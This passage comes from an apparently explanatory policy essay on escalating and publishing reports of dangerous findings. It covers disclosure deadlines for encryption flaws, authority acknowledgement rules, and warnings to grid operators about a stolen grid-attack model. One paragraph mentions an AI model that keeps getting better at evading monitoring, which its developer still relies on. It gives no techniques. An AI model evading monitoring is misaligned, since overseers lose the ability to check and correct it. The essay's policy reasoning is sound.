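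Publication needs a flexible deadline. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, but that would be much too short for a flaw in encryption. Even after bringing the date forward by several years, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption standards only in the first half of 2027. A rule could set a default of, say, one year and let an independent reviewer extend it while repairs continued. Meanwhile, the custodian could publish how many reports it had escalated, so the public would know the channel was in use.

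### If the authority does not act

If the forum reports the stolen grid model on Monday and hears nothing by Wednesday, it cannot tell whether officials have ignored the report or are watching the thief's server and staying quiet to avoid alerting him. Similarly, someone who knew of the cryptography findings in September but not of the talks with the government could easily have mistaken months of consultation for neglect, and done damage by publishing.

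The authority should have to acknowledge a report within hours, name the official responsible and give a date for its next update to the custodian, though it needn't reveal its plans. If it misses that date, the custodian should be free to send the same report to the second recipient, and to the legislators if the second recipient doesn't respond either.

Officials who examine a report and conclude that the danger is exaggerated have acted on it, even if the custodian disagrees. A forum that kept approaching other offices until one agreed with it would soon lose its members. The forum could reasonably ask for one more technical opinion, preferably from someone who can run the model, and then stop unless it learned something new.

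Warning the people at risk is a separate step from telling officials, as it was in *Tarasoff*, and is sometimes more useful. The forum should send grid operators their version of the report without waiting for every official to review it, because the operators need time for repairs.

Publication is harder to justify for the grid model, since it would advertise the attack to people who hadn't thought of it. But if the evaluator whose client's model keeps getting better at evading monitoring described that trend without the techniques, outsiders would learn little they could misuse. Public pressure might also persuade the developer to stop relying on the model after officials had failed to.

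The custodian has to secure its right to take these later steps before it makes the first report. The rule that contributors sign up to should include the steps, and any protection from lawsuits should cover them. The government's written assurance should state that the custodian may keep using its own copy of the information for these purposes. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers risk having officials classify their own work and forbid them to read it. A custodian in that position could not warn anyone else, even if the authority stayed silent.
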